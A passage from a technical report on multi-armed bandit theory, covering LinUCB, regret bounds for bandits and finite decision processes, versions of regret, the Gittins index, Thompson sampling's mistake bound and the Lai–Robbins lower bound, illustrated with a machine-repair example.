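where θ is a list of d unknown weights that stays the same in every round. If each treatment's failure probability rises or falls in a straight line with age, two numbers describe each treatment, and θ has six entries. A failure on a ten-year-old machine then also says something about the same treatment on a twelve-year-old one.

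*LinUCB* is a standard algorithm for this model. It first estimates θ from the feature vectors x of the arms it has played and their losses L:

G = λI + Σ x xᵀ  and  θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ x L

This is least-squares regression with a small constant λ that keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce (I is the identity matrix). It then plays the arm with the smallest value of

xₜ(a)ᵀθ̂ − α √(xₜ(a)ᵀ G⁻¹ xₜ(a))

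The first term is the predicted loss. The square root measures how uncertain the prediction is, and it shrinks as the learner plays arms with similar features. The constant α sets the weight of this uncertainty. The learner may therefore choose an arm because its predicted loss is low or because the learner knows little about it. The name comes from the version with rewards, where the learner adds the margin and picks the highest *upper confidence bound*. If each arm has its own coordinate, the square root is 1/√(λ + N(a)), where N(a) is the number of times the learner has played arm a, so the rule becomes one for ordinary bandits.

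With a suitable α, the regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of arms. This bound assumes that the linear model is correct. If failure rates follow a curve, the margins shrink around the wrong line, and the learner can become confident in a worse arm.

### Whether bandits are reinforcement learning

Textbooks on reinforcement learning tend to treat bandits as its simplest case. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) introduces them as a "detour" on the way to decision processes with more than one state. Slivkins also considers reinforcement learning the more general problem, so he leaves it out of his bandit textbook. Seldin sees no clear boundary and thinks either field could count as part of the other. As a rule of thumb, he assigns problems with changing states to reinforcement learning and the rest to online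 learning.

Seldin's view has a mathematical basis, because each problem can be turned into the other. A bandit is a decision process with one state. Conversely, if a decision process restarts after every episode of H steps, the total loss of a fixed policy in one episode is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Each policy can then serve as an arm of a stochastic bandit, though the number of arms is enormous. The technicians could apply this idea to the machine they service every week by patching for ten weeks and then overhauling for ten. Starting from a sound machine, they would record average losses of 0.55 for patching and 0.3 for overhauling, and choose correctly. Online learning also includes problems that the standard decision process leaves out, such as spam filtering, where the losses follow no fixed distribution.

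Read and Žliobaitė describe bandits as "reinforcement learning without any observations from the underlying concept", where the concept is the process that generates the cases. This fits awkwardly with their own definition of reinforcement learning, in which the learner outputs an action that can affect the future stream of data, because a bandit learner's action has no such effect. The description also fits contextual bandits poorly, since the learner does observe something about each case and still has no need to plan. It fits the weekly service better if the technicians cannot inspect the machine. Their actions then change a state they cannot see, which makes the problem a *partially observable* decision process.

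### Regret in finite decision processes

Read and Žliobaitė write that theoretical guarantees are "more tangible" for bandits than for reinforcement learning in general. Decision processes with finitely many states and actions are a good test of this claim, because researchers have studied them most closely.

Chen and colleagues consider a learner that plays episodes of H steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and compare it with the best policy. The transition probabilities may differ between steps of an episode. Over a total of T steps, the best possible worst-case regret is of order H√(SKT), up to logarithmic factors. The table uses three actions, ten states or contexts, episodes of ten steps and a total of a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

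| Problem | Worst-case regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | √(KT) | 1,732 |
| Contextual bandit with S contexts | √(SKT) | 5,477 |
| Decision process with S states and H steps | H√(SKT) | 54,772 |

The learner in the decision process needs SH² = 1,000 times as many steps as the bandit learner to reach the same average regret per step.

Chen and colleagues give a heuristic derivation of this rate. Their algorithms attach a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, as LinUCB does, and the sum of these margins limits the regret. For an action that the learner has tried N times in a given state and step, the margin is about √(v/N), where v is the variance of the losses still to come. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the margins is at most

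√(Σ 1/N) × √(Σ v)

Each of the SKH combinations of state, action and step contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … to the first sum. This series grows only logarithmically, so the first sum is about SKH, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the second sum, the variances in one episode add up to at most H² on average, because the total loss of an episode lies between 0 and H. Over T/H episodes, the second sum is therefore at most HT on average. The square root of the product of these two estimates is √(SKH × HT) = H√(SKT), which reduces to the bandit rate √(KT) when S = H = 1.

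The proof that no algorithm can do better uses a process with two states, which can be thought of as a working machine and a broken one. A broken machine stays broken until the episode ends. At each step, every action breaks a working machine with probability about 1/H, but one action is very slightly safer than the others. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem at every step. The differences between the arms are hard to detect, but each wrong choice raises the chance that the machine will be broken for the rest of the episode.

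So the rates for finite decision processes are as sharp as those for bandits, at least in this setting. There are still several ways in which bandit guarantees are more tangible:

- **Settled cases.** Optimal regret at every sample size is known to be achievable only for episodes of fixed length whose transitions may change from step to step. The question remains open for discounted processes, and for fixed-length episodes in which the transitions are the same at every step.
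- **Waiting time.** UCB-VI, an algorithm from 2017, has a proof of optimal regret only after about S³KH³ episodes, or three million in the example. A later algorithm, MVP, removes this wait. It recomputes its policy only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two. Nobody knows whether UCB-VI really needs the wait or whether the proof is too weak.
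- **Constants.** Chen and colleagues prove that the expected regret of a standard bandit algorithm is at most 8√(KT ln(T²/δ)), where δ is a parameter of the algorithm. With three arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 76,700, or less than 0.08 per round. For decision processes, their proofs contain a logarithmic factor that starts with 40,000 (log₂ n)³, where n is the number of episodes. For the example with a million episodes, the whole factor exceeds two billion, and the resulting bound is larger than the total number of steps. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but at that scale the proof does not guarantee it.

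### Learning from the total alone

These results assume that the learner sees every state it visits and the loss at every step. Sometimes the learner sees only a total at the end, as when technicians carry out a whole day's maintenance plan and then learn only the total downtime. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies this case, in which the learner picks a policy for an episode and then sees only the total reward, not the states it passed through.

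We could treat each policy as an arm, but with K actions and S possible states at each of H steps, there are K^(SH) policies. The bandit regret rate then becomes K^(SH/2) √n over n episodes. Zhuo and colleagues found an algorithm with regret of roughly (KS)^H √n. The table compares the main factor multiplying √n under different kinds of feedback, for three actions, ten states per step and five steps, with the total reward of an episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

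| What the learner sees | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions and every reward | √(HSK) | 12 |
| States, actions and the total reward | HSK | 150 |
| Total reward only | (KS)^H | 24.3 million |
| Total reward only, with each policy as an arm | K^(SH/2) | 850 billion |

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. To test an action at a given step, it plays random actions before that step, so that it has some chance of reaching every state, and the best actions found so far after it. It then discards the actions whose average totals are clearly too low and repeats the process with half the margin of error. The exponential factor arises because random play can miss the sequence of actions that leads to an important state. Each additional step can divide the chance of reaching that state by K, and the learner does not observe which episodes reached it.

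Some exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable. Zhuo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order K^(H/2) √n, even with two states per step. For three actions and 20 steps, that factor is 59,049. They call their algorithm nearly optimal, but in the five-step example its bound has a factor of 24.3 million, against 16 for the lower bound. If that example had only two states per step, the simple method would have the better bound, with a factor of 3⁵ = 243 against 6⁵ = 7,776, but it would have to keep a record for each of 59,049 policies.

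Problems with more structure are easier. Suppose a seller has c identical items and receives H offers one at a time, each of which she must accept or refuse immediately. The state is the number of items left, which can only fall. For problems of this kind, Zhuo and colleagues reduce the factor to roughly (HK)^c, which is polynomial in the number of offers when c is fixed. In their experiments on this selling problem, the algorithm performed about as well as UCB-VI, which is given every state and reward.

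## What regret measures

The regret defined at the start of this report compares the learner with the arm that has the lowest mean loss. Two other quantities are also called regret, and the best possible bounds on them grow at different rates.

### Three versions of regret

Take the table of losses again, and let ℓ(t, a) be the loss of arm a in round t. *Realized regret* is the learner's total loss minus the smallest total of any single arm in the table:

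Σₜ ℓ(t, A(t)) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(t, a)

This number describes one run of the game, and it can be negative. Suppose treatment 1 works on the first machine and fails on the second, and treatment 2 does the opposite. Technicians who happen to use treatment 1 and then treatment 2 have no failures, while either treatment alone would have failed once.

*Expected regret* is the average of realized regret over the randomness in the losses and the learner's choices. Each run's regret compares the learner with the arm that did best in that run.

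*Pseudo-regret* is the R(T) of the earlier sections, in which the learner competes with the same arm in every run.

Expected regret is never smaller than pseudo-regret, because the minimum of several random totals is on average no larger than the smallest of their averages. Seldin illustrates the gap with K fair coins, where each coin is an arm whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every learner and every fixed arm has an expected total loss of T/2, so pseudo-regret is 0 for every learner. But after T rounds, the luckiest coin's total is typically about √(T ln K / 2) below T/2, so every learner has an expected regret of about that size. With 100 coins and 1,000 rounds, the formula gives 48, but it is accurate only for large K, and a normal approximation gives 40. Seldin explains that the competitor gets K tries at tossing T coins and keeps the best one, whereas the learner gets one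 try.

The learner can do nothing about this difference. Subtracting one version from the other leaves

expected regret − pseudo-regret = T μ⋆ − E[minₐ Σₜ ℓ(t, a)]

and the learner's choices do not appear on the right-hand side. The two versions therefore rank any two learners in the same order, but expected regret also includes a term for luck. Because random totals over T rounds fluctuate by about √T, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, point out that in general no bound on expected regret can be better than order √T. Pseudo-regret can stay below a multiple of ln T, so most work on stochastic bandits uses it.

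The luck term is large only when arms are nearly tied. Over 1,000 alerts, treatment 1 fails about 100 fewer times than treatment 2. If their outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is only 19, so treatment 1 is almost certainly the best in hindsight too. The term is zero when all the losses are fixed before play begins, as in Seldin's games with arbitrary losses, because the benchmark is then not random.

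### One fixed arm as the benchmark

All three versions compare the learner with someone who never changes arms, which may seem a weak competitor. If the treatments' outcomes on a machine are independent, all three treatments fail on only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of machines. Someone who could foresee every outcome would have 30 failures in 1,000 alerts. Always using treatment 1 would lead to 200, so even technicians with zero regret would have 170 more failures than someone with perfect foresight.

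In the stochastic bandit, however, nobody can act on that foresight. As in the derivation of regret, the expected loss of each choice is μ(A(t)), which is at least μ⋆, so no policy has an expected total below T μ⋆, even if it knows all the distributions and switches arms as often as it likes. Always playing an arm with mean μ⋆ is therefore optimal, and the 170 failures result from not knowing the distributions.

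This defence depends on the assumptions of the stochastic bandit. Suppose treatment 1 fails on 20% of the first 500 machines and on 60% of the next 500, while treatment 2 fails on 30% throughout. The best fixed choice is treatment 2, with 300 failures, but switching from treatment 1 to treatment 2 halfway gives 250. Technicians with zero regret could therefore still have 50 avoidable failures. The comparison is even less clear if an opponent chooses the losses in response to the learner's moves. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call regret ambiguous in this case because playing the fixed arm might have changed the losses, which is also why regret was misleading in the weekly service. *Losses that follow no fixed distribution* covers both problems.

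### Sublinear regret and average loss

Regret is *sublinear* if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. The learner's expected total loss is T μ⋆ + R(T), so its average loss per round is μ⋆ + R(T)/T, which approaches the best arm's mean loss μ⋆ when regret is sublinear. Technicians with a regret of √(KT) would have a failure rate of 25.5% over 1,000 alerts and 20.5% over 100,000, compared with 20% for treatment 1.

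The decomposition by arms also shows that if regret is sublinear, each inferior arm's expected share of the plays must go to zero, since E[N(a)]/T is at most R(T)/(T Δ(a)). The number of plays can still grow without limit, as it does under Robbins's rule with its ever rarer forced tosses. To determine how long the learner needs to get close to μ⋆, we need a bound with a definite rate, not just sublinearity.

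### Why logarithmic and square-root bounds can both hold

Seldin proves the following bound for UCB1, a standard algorithm that *Algorithms for random losses* explains:

R(T) ≤ 6 Σₐ (ln T)/Δ(a) + 4.3 Σₐ Δ(a)

Both sums run over the inferior arms. This bound is instance-dependent, meaning that for every problem there is a constant C such that the regret is at most C ln T for every horizon T ≥ 2. C may depend on the problem, and it grows without limit as the gaps shrink. A worst-case bound reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that a single constant c, which can't depend on the gaps, keeps the regret at most c√(KT) for every horizon and every problem with K arms.

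UCB1 satisfies both kinds of bound, except that its worst-case bound has an extra logarithm. The proof of the bound above shows that UCB1 plays an inferior arm at most 6 (ln T)/Δ(a)² + 4.3 times on average. Multiplying by Δ(a)² and taking square roots gives

Δ(a) √E[N(a)] ≤ √(6 ln T + 4.3)

Regret is the sum of Δ(a) √E[N(a)] × √E[N(a)] over the arms. The first factor is at most √(6 ln T + 4.3). The plays add up to T, so the sum of the second factors is at most √(KT), and therefore

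R(T) ≤ √(KT (6 ln T + 4.3))

The result no longer depends on the gaps. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses the same argument for a close relative of UCB1.

For example, with two arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 6 (ln T)/Δ and, as before, at most ΔT.

| Gap Δ | 6 (ln T)/Δ | ΔT | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
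| 0.3 | 276 | 300,000 | 276 |
| 0.1 | 829 | 100,000 | 829 |
| 0.0091 | 9,109 | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| 0.001 | 82,893 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The bound is largest at a gap of about 0.009. At a horizon of 1,000 rounds, it is largest at a gap of about 0.2, so the hardest problem depends on the horizon. On any one problem, the regret of UCB1 eventually grows only with the logarithm of T, but if we choose a new problem for each horizon, it can grow like the square root of T. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) quotes a lower bound of the same order. For every algorithm and every T of at least K, there is a problem with regret of at least √(KT)/20, though it may be a different problem for each T.

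Kaufmann and Garivier add that a logarithmic bound is not very interesting when some arms are very close to the best, and that a worst-case bound may then be preferable. For the three treatments, neither bound for UCB1 is useful at 1,000 alerts. The logarithmic bound is 554 extra failures and the worst-case bound is 370, while always using treatment 3 would cause only 300. After a million alerts, the bounds are 1,107 and 16,172, and always using treatment 3 would cause 300,000.

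### When only the final choice counts

Regret includes every loss during learning, but the learner does not always care about all of them. Bubeck and colleagues contrast two trials. In a trial with severely ill patients, the wrong treatment harms them, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing formulas for a skin cream cares instead about how good the formula it finally sells is.

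Tasks of the second kind are called *pure exploration*. In *best-arm identification*, the learner has to name the best arm after a testing phase. Kaufmann and Garivier describe two settings. With a *fixed budget*, the number of trials is given and the learner minimizes the probability of naming the wrong arm. With *fixed confidence*, the learner decides when to stop, must keep the probability of error below a given limit, and minimizes the expected number of trials. Both settings count all wrong answers equally. *Simple regret* accounts for the size of the mistake, because it is the gap of the arm the learner recommends. For the technicians it is 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

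Low cumulative regret helps here up to a point. If the learner recommends an arm drawn at random from its own record of plays, its expected simple regret is exactly R(T)/T, so sublinear regret leads to good recommendations in the end. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that very low cumulative regret makes the recommendation improve slowly. Their theorem covers problems with at least three arms and losses of 0 or 1, in which all the failure probabilities differ and none is zero. If a learner's regret is at most of order ln T on every problem, its expected simple regret can fall no faster than some power of T, such as 1/T³, whatever rule it uses for the recommendation. With an equal split of the trials, it falls exponentially. (The theorem holds for some numbering of the arms, since a rule that always recommends arm 1 will sometimes be right by luck.)

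This is because a learner with low regret gives up on an unlucky arm too early. Suppose treatment 1 fails in all its trials. The record then looks the same as if the treatment never worked, and a learner with logarithmic regret can give a useless treatment only about c ln T trials, for some constant c. The probability that treatment 1 fails in all of those trials is 0.2^(c ln T), or about T^(−1.6c). Under an equal split, treatment 1 gets T/3 trials however badly it does, and the probability that all of them fail is 0.2^(T/3). The proof also lets the worst treatment fail every time, so that the record doesn't distinguish the best from the worst. This rules out learners that would recommend a treatment that has always failed.

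For an equal split, Bubeck and colleagues bound the expected simple regret by

Σₐ Δ(a) exp(−Δ(a)² ⌊T/K⌋)

where ⌊T/K⌋ is the number of trials per arm. For the three treatments, this is 0.0036 after 1,000 trials and 0.0000045 after 3,000. But the larger trial causes 400 extra failures along the way. In their variant of UCB1, a parameter α sets how much the learner explores. Raising α from 2 to 3 roughly doubles the exponent in the guarantee on simple regret, from 1/T² to 1/T⁴, and increases the main term in the bound on cumulative regret by half.

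The theorem concerns large T. For small and moderate T, Bubeck and colleagues found that algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can give better recommendations than an equal split, which gives clearly inferior arms as many trials as close contenders. Simple regret is less well understood than identifying the best arm, and *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls it the least understood measure for pure exploration.

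### Discounted losses and the Gittins index

Another aim is to minimize the total loss discounted by a factor γ, as in decision processes. In the Bayesian version of the problem, the learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over what each arm might be like, and updates it after each loss. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the bandit problem so exhausted Allied analysts in the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

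John Gittins solved it in the 1970s. He gave each arm a number, now called its *Gittins index*, that depends only on that arm's own record. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) states it for rewards. For losses it becomes

G = min over τ of E[Σ γᵗ L(t)] / E[Σ γᵗ]

Here L(t) is the arm's loss when the learner plays it t rounds from now, and both sums run from t = 0 to τ − 1. The minimum is over all rules τ for when to stop playing the arm after at least one play. The index is thus the lowest discounted average loss the learner can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, define it by comparing the arm with a sure alternative. In the repair example, the alternative would be a treatment with a known failure probability. The index is the value of that probability at which the technicians would be equally happy to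 try the uncertain treatment once more or to switch to the known one for good.

Suppose the technicians know that treatment 2 fails 30% of the time. A new treatment is equally likely to be treatment 1, which fails 20% of the time, or a dud that always fails. Its expected loss on the next machine is 0.6, twice that of treatment 2. But after a single success, the technicians would know that it is treatment 1 and could use it from then on. With γ = 0.9, the best stopping rule is to stop if the first trial fails and otherwise continue forever. Its discounted loss is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2/0.1 = 1.32, and its discounted number of plays is 1 + 0.4 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.6. The index is 1.32/4.6 = 0.287, which is below 0.3, so they should try the new treatment.

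Gittins proved that always playing the arm with the best index is optimal. This turns a problem with K arms into K problems with one arm each. The theorem requires that the arms be independent and that each arm stay unchanged while the learner plays others. It also requires either discounting at a constant rate over an infinite horizon or, in Scully and Terenin's version, a process that is certain to end. They call the statement "rather fragile", but report that rules based on the index often work well where it is no longer optimal.

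### Settling on the wrong arm

An optimal learner of this kind can settle on an inferior arm and never find out. If the new treatment fails on its first trial, the probability that it is treatment 1 drops from 1/2 to 1/6, and its index rises to 0.503. The technicians go back to treatment 2 and learn nothing more about the new treatment, so its index stays at 0.503 and they never try it again. If the new treatment is treatment 1, this happens with probability 0.2.

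Rothschild discovered this effect in economics in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). According to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*, a firm that does not know its demand curve and experiments optimally may end up charging the wrong price and never learn of its mistake. Brezzi and Lai generalized the result in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000). *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) reports that an optimal learner that discounts the future and has independent arms always has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm.

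The technicians' choice is reasonable. With γ = 0.9, using a treatment that is worse by 0.1 forever is as bad as one failure today, and another trial has only a 13% chance of success. With γ = 0.99, the future matters more, and the best policy is to give up only after two failures in a row, which reduces the probability of abandoning treatment 1 to 4%. This probability shrinks as γ approaches 1, but it is never zero.

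This policy does poorly on regret, however. If the new treatment is treatment 1, the technicians with γ = 0.9 have an expected regret of about 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per alert forever, so their regret grows linearly in T. A policy can therefore be optimal for discounted losses and still fail the weakest requirement of regret analysis. Jacko traces the disagreement to different schools of research. Followers of Robbins insist on eventually finding the better arm and only then consider the losses incurred in finding it, while followers of Gittins use the discount factor to determine how much learning is worthwhile. The choice should depend on how long the decisions will matter. A factor of 0.9 gives all the alerts after the fiftieth about 0.5% of the total weight, which would be hard to justify if those machines matter as much as the first ones.

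### Counting mistakes

A learner can also be judged by how often it plays the wrong arm, whatever the size of the gap. Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as the best possible policy. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm with the best draw. Other researchers had conjectured this bound in 2014 and proved it for two arms, where no smaller factor is possible. An early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 produced the general proof.

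The comparison is with the best policy that starts from the same prior. A player who knew the best arm would make no mistakes, so no multiple of that player's count could serve as a bound. The theorem has these assumptions:

- Chance draws the arms from the learner's prior, and the result is an average over that draw. It does not promise a factor of two for each possible set of arms.
- The arms are independent under the prior, so that playing one reveals nothing about another.
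- An arm's outcomes advance only when the learner plays it. They may depend on each other in any way, so a treatment could get better with every use.
- A best arm exists with probability one. If several arms tie, the lowest-numbered one counts as the best, and playing any of the others is a mistake.

Under these conditions the factor of two holds at every horizon. It also holds if later mistakes count for less, as with discounting.

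A single round shows where the factor of two comes from. Let q be the probability, given what the learner knows, that the most likely arm is the best one. Playing that arm is a mistake with probability 1 − q. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, so it is right with probability at least q² and wrong with probability at most 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q), which is at most twice 1 − q. With two arms and q = 0.9, playing the most likely arm is a mistake with probability 0.1, and Thompson sampling makes a mistake with probability 0.18. Over many rounds, the two policies also collect different information, and most of the proof shows that this difference never raises the factor above two.

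A play of treatment 3 adds three times as much regret as a play of treatment 2, so a bound on mistakes does not carry over to regret with the same factor. A learner that makes twice as many mistakes as another can have six times the regret, if all its mistakes are plays of treatment 3 and all the other learner's are plays of treatment 2.

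## The least regret any algorithm can achieve

Lower bounds on regret hold for every possible algorithm. Their proofs all compare the learner's problem with a similar one in which a different arm is best.

Suppose the technicians give up on treatment 2 if it fails at least twice in its first five trials. It fails on 30% of machines, so they drop it with probability 47%, which is the right decision because treatment 1 is better. Now consider a *rival problem* in which treatment 2 fails on only 10% of machines and everything else is the same. Treatment 2 is now the best, but the rule still drops it with probability 8%. This mistake causes about 100 extra failures over 1,000 alerts, so the 8% chance of making it adds about 8 to the expected regret. Over 100,000 alerts, it adds about 800.

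The technicians don't know whether they face the actual problem or the rival, so they must use the same rule for both, which makes the same choices whenever the records are the same. Their only option is to try treatment 2 more often, which raises their regret in the actual problem.

The probability of a mix-up shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each trial, so after n trials it is about e^(−cn), where c is a KL divergence. A mix-up causes regret proportional to T, which makes the expected regret from mix-ups proportional to T e^(−cn). To keep this from growing with T, n has to be about (ln T)/c, which is why regret grows at least logarithmically.

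### KL divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how fast samples from a distribution P reveal that they do not come from another distribution Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

For two coins that land tails with probabilities p and q, it becomes

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a treatment fails 30% of the time, but someone believes it fails only 20% of the time. Each failure is 1.5 times as likely at 30% as at 20%, so it adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the logarithm of the odds in favor of 30%. Each success is 0.875 times as likely and subtracts 0.134. The average gain per trial is 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134 = 0.028, which is kl(0.3, 0.2). Odds of 100 to 1 require a total of ln 100 = 4.6, or about 160 trials. For treatment 3, kl(0.5, 0.2) = 0.223, so about 21 trials are enough.

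The order of the two distributions matters. If P is a fair coin and Q never lands tails, a single tail rules out Q, and the divergence is infinite. If P never lands tails and Q is fair, each head only doubles the odds in favor of P, and the divergence is ln 2 = 0.69. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give simple limits on the coin version:

2(p − q)² ≤ kl(p, q) ≤ (p − q)²/(q(1 − q))

Halving a small gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to tell two arms apart. Slivkins uses KL divergence to prove that any rule that distinguishes a fair coin from one with bias ½ + δ, with 99% accuracy in both cases, needs more than 1/(16δ²) tosses. For δ = 0.05 this bound is 25 tosses, far below the roughly 2,200 that a normal approximation gives, but it grows at the correct rate, 1/δ², as δ shrinks.

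### The Lai–Robbins theorem

In 1985 Lai and Robbins found the smallest possible constant in front of ln T. Their theorem applies to learners that do reasonably well on every problem. More precisely, the learner's regret must grow more slowly than any power of T, so that R(T)/T^α goes to zero for every α > 0, whatever the arms' mean losses are. Such a learner is called *consistent*. For arms with losses of 0 or 1, a consistent learner's expected number of plays of each inferior arm satisfies

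lim inf E[N(a)]/ln T ≥ 1/kl(μ(a), μ⋆)

as T goes to infinity. In other words, the learner must eventually play arm a at least about (ln T)/kl(μ(a), μ⋆) times. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up the arms gives the bound on regret:

lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ Σₐ Δ(a)/kl(μ(a), μ⋆)

For the three treatments, the constant is 4.9:

| Treatment | Gap | kl(μ(a), 0.2) | Plays per unit of ln T | Regret per unit of ln T |
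|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 35.5 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.223 | 4.5 | 1.34 |
| Both | | | 40.0 | 4.89 |

At T = 1,000, ln T is 6.9 and the formula gives 34 extra failures, from about 245 plays of treatment 2 and 31 of treatment 3. Treatment 2 is the better of the two but accounts for most of the regret, because ruling it out takes eight times as many trials, even though each use adds only a third as much regret. The bound proved for UCB1 has a constant of 80 for the same problem, about 16 times the formula's 4.9. Some algorithms do reach 4.9 in the long run (see *Algorithms for random losses*), but on rare occasions their regret is very large (see *When low average regret is not enough*). *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) describes this result by Fan and Glynn.

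The theorem would be false without its consistency condition. A learner that always plays arm 1 never collects any evidence, yet it has zero regret in the repair example because treatment 1 happens to be the best. If the worst treatment were numbered 1 instead, the same learner would have a regret of 0.3T. Consistency excludes such learners but is otherwise a mild limit on how fast regret can grow. Slivkins notes that even a regret of (log T)^1000 would satisfy it.

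The bound assumes that the learner must also do well on the rival problem, so it weakens or disappears if the learner can rule that problem out. Suppose the best treatment never fails, so that kl(μ(a), 0) is infinite. The technicians can then use each treatment until it first fails, then stop using it. Each inferior treatment causes at most one failure, so their regret never exceeds 2, even if they don't know in advance that a perfect treatment exists.

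Knowing the best mean loss also helps. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) analyzes an algorithm that is given μ⋆ and whose regret stays below a fixed limit at every horizon. If the technicians know that the best treatment fails on exactly 20% of machines, they can reject treatment 2 on its own record, because they already know it cannot fail on only 19%. The limit is large, about 2,300 for the three treatments. Knowing only the gap between two arms does not remove the logarithm from the regret, because the learner still has to find out which arm is better.

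### The proof

Garivier and colleagues derive the theorem from one inequality. Take any two bandit problems with the same number of arms, and let Z be any number between 0 and 1 that the learner's record determines. Write E for averages in the actual problem and E′ for averages in the rival. Then

Σₐ E[N(a)] KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z])

where νₐ and ν′ₐ are arm a's loss distributions in the two problems. The left side is the expected evidence in the whole record. The right side is the evidence in the summary Z. The proof of the theorem then has five steps.

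1. **Choose the rival.** Change only the inferior arm a, giving it a mean loss of μ⋆ − ε for some small ε, so that it becomes the best arm.
2. **Add up the evidence.** The learner uses the same rule in both problems, so its choices alone carry no evidence about which problem it faces. Losses from the unchanged arms carry none either. Each play of arm a contributes kl(μ(a), μ⋆ − ε) on average, and the total is E[N(a)] times that amount.
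3. **Summarize the record.** Let Z be the share of rounds in which the learner plays arm a. A summary never contains more evidence than the full record, which gives the inequality above.
4. **Use consistency.** In the actual problem, arm a is inferior, so its share of the rounds goes to zero. In the rival it is the best, and a consistent learner spends fewer than T^α rounds on the other arms once T is large. The two average shares are thus close to 0 and 1, and the divergence between them is at least about (1 − α) ln T.
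5. **Divide.** The learner must play arm a at least about (1 − α)(ln T)/kl(μ(a), μ⋆ − ε) times. Since α and ε can be as small as we like, the theorem follows.

Older proofs, including the one in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, take the same approach but use a *change of measure*, which reweights the probability of each record under one problem to get its probability under the other.

### Regret before the logarithm

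A consistent learner can have fewer than 34 extra failures over 1,000 alerts, because the theorem describes growth as T goes to infinity and consistency doesn't limit what a learner does early on. For example, a learner could use treatment 1 for the first 1,000 alerts, whatever happened, and then switch to a good algorithm. It would be consistent, and its regret at 1,000 alerts would be zero.

The regret of sensible algorithms also falls below the formula's value. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, tested several algorithms on bandit problems built from movie ratings. After 20,000 rounds on one problem, IMED, which matches the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run, had 0.56 times the regret given by the formula, while UCB1 had 4.0 times. Garivier and colleagues show the same effect for Thompson sampling on a problem with six arms, and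 they explain it with a correction term. The least possible number of plays is (ln T)/kl(μ(a), μ⋆) minus a term of order ln ln T, which matters at any observable horizon. Their explicit bound with this correction stays at or below zero until T exceeds ten trillion.

A guarantee for a fixed horizon has to refer to the regret on the rival as well. *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) quotes one from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook:

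E[N(a)] ≥ [ln(gT/4) − ln(R(T) + R′(T))] / kl(μ(a), μ′(a))

Here R(T) and R′(T) are the learner's regrets on the actual problem and the rival, and μ′(a) is arm a's mean loss in the rival. The quantity g is the smaller of arm a's gap in the actual problem and its lead over the other arms in the rival. For treatment 2, g is at most 0.1. At 1,000 alerts, the bound is therefore informative only if the two regrets add up to less than 25. At a million alerts, if they add up to 100, the technicians must use treatment 2 at least 94 times. The asymptotic formula gives 490.

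Garivier and colleagues divide the growth of regret into three phases. At first the learner has too little data to tell the arms apart, so it plays them about equally often and its regret grows almost linearly. In a transition phase, it begins to detect differences between the arms. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when new data mostly confirm the learner's earlier findings.

Suppose two treatments fail on 50% and 51% of machines. The Lai–Robbins formula is then 50 ln T, or 345 at 1,000 rounds, although always choosing the worse treatment would cause only 10 extra failures on average. The formula exceeds the largest possible regret, 0.01T, until about round 54,500.

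To bound the linear phase from below, Garivier and colleagues consider learners that play the best arm at least as often as random choice would on every problem. For such a learner,

E[N(a)] ≥ (T/K)(1 − √(2T kl(μ(a), μ⋆)))

An inferior arm therefore gets at least half as many plays as under random choice for the first 1/(8 kl(μ(a), μ⋆)) rounds. This formula gives 625 rounds for failure rates of 50% and 51%, but only about four for treatment 2 in the repair example. In the paper's simulations with Thompson sampling, the initial phase of linear regret appeared to last longer than the bound requires.

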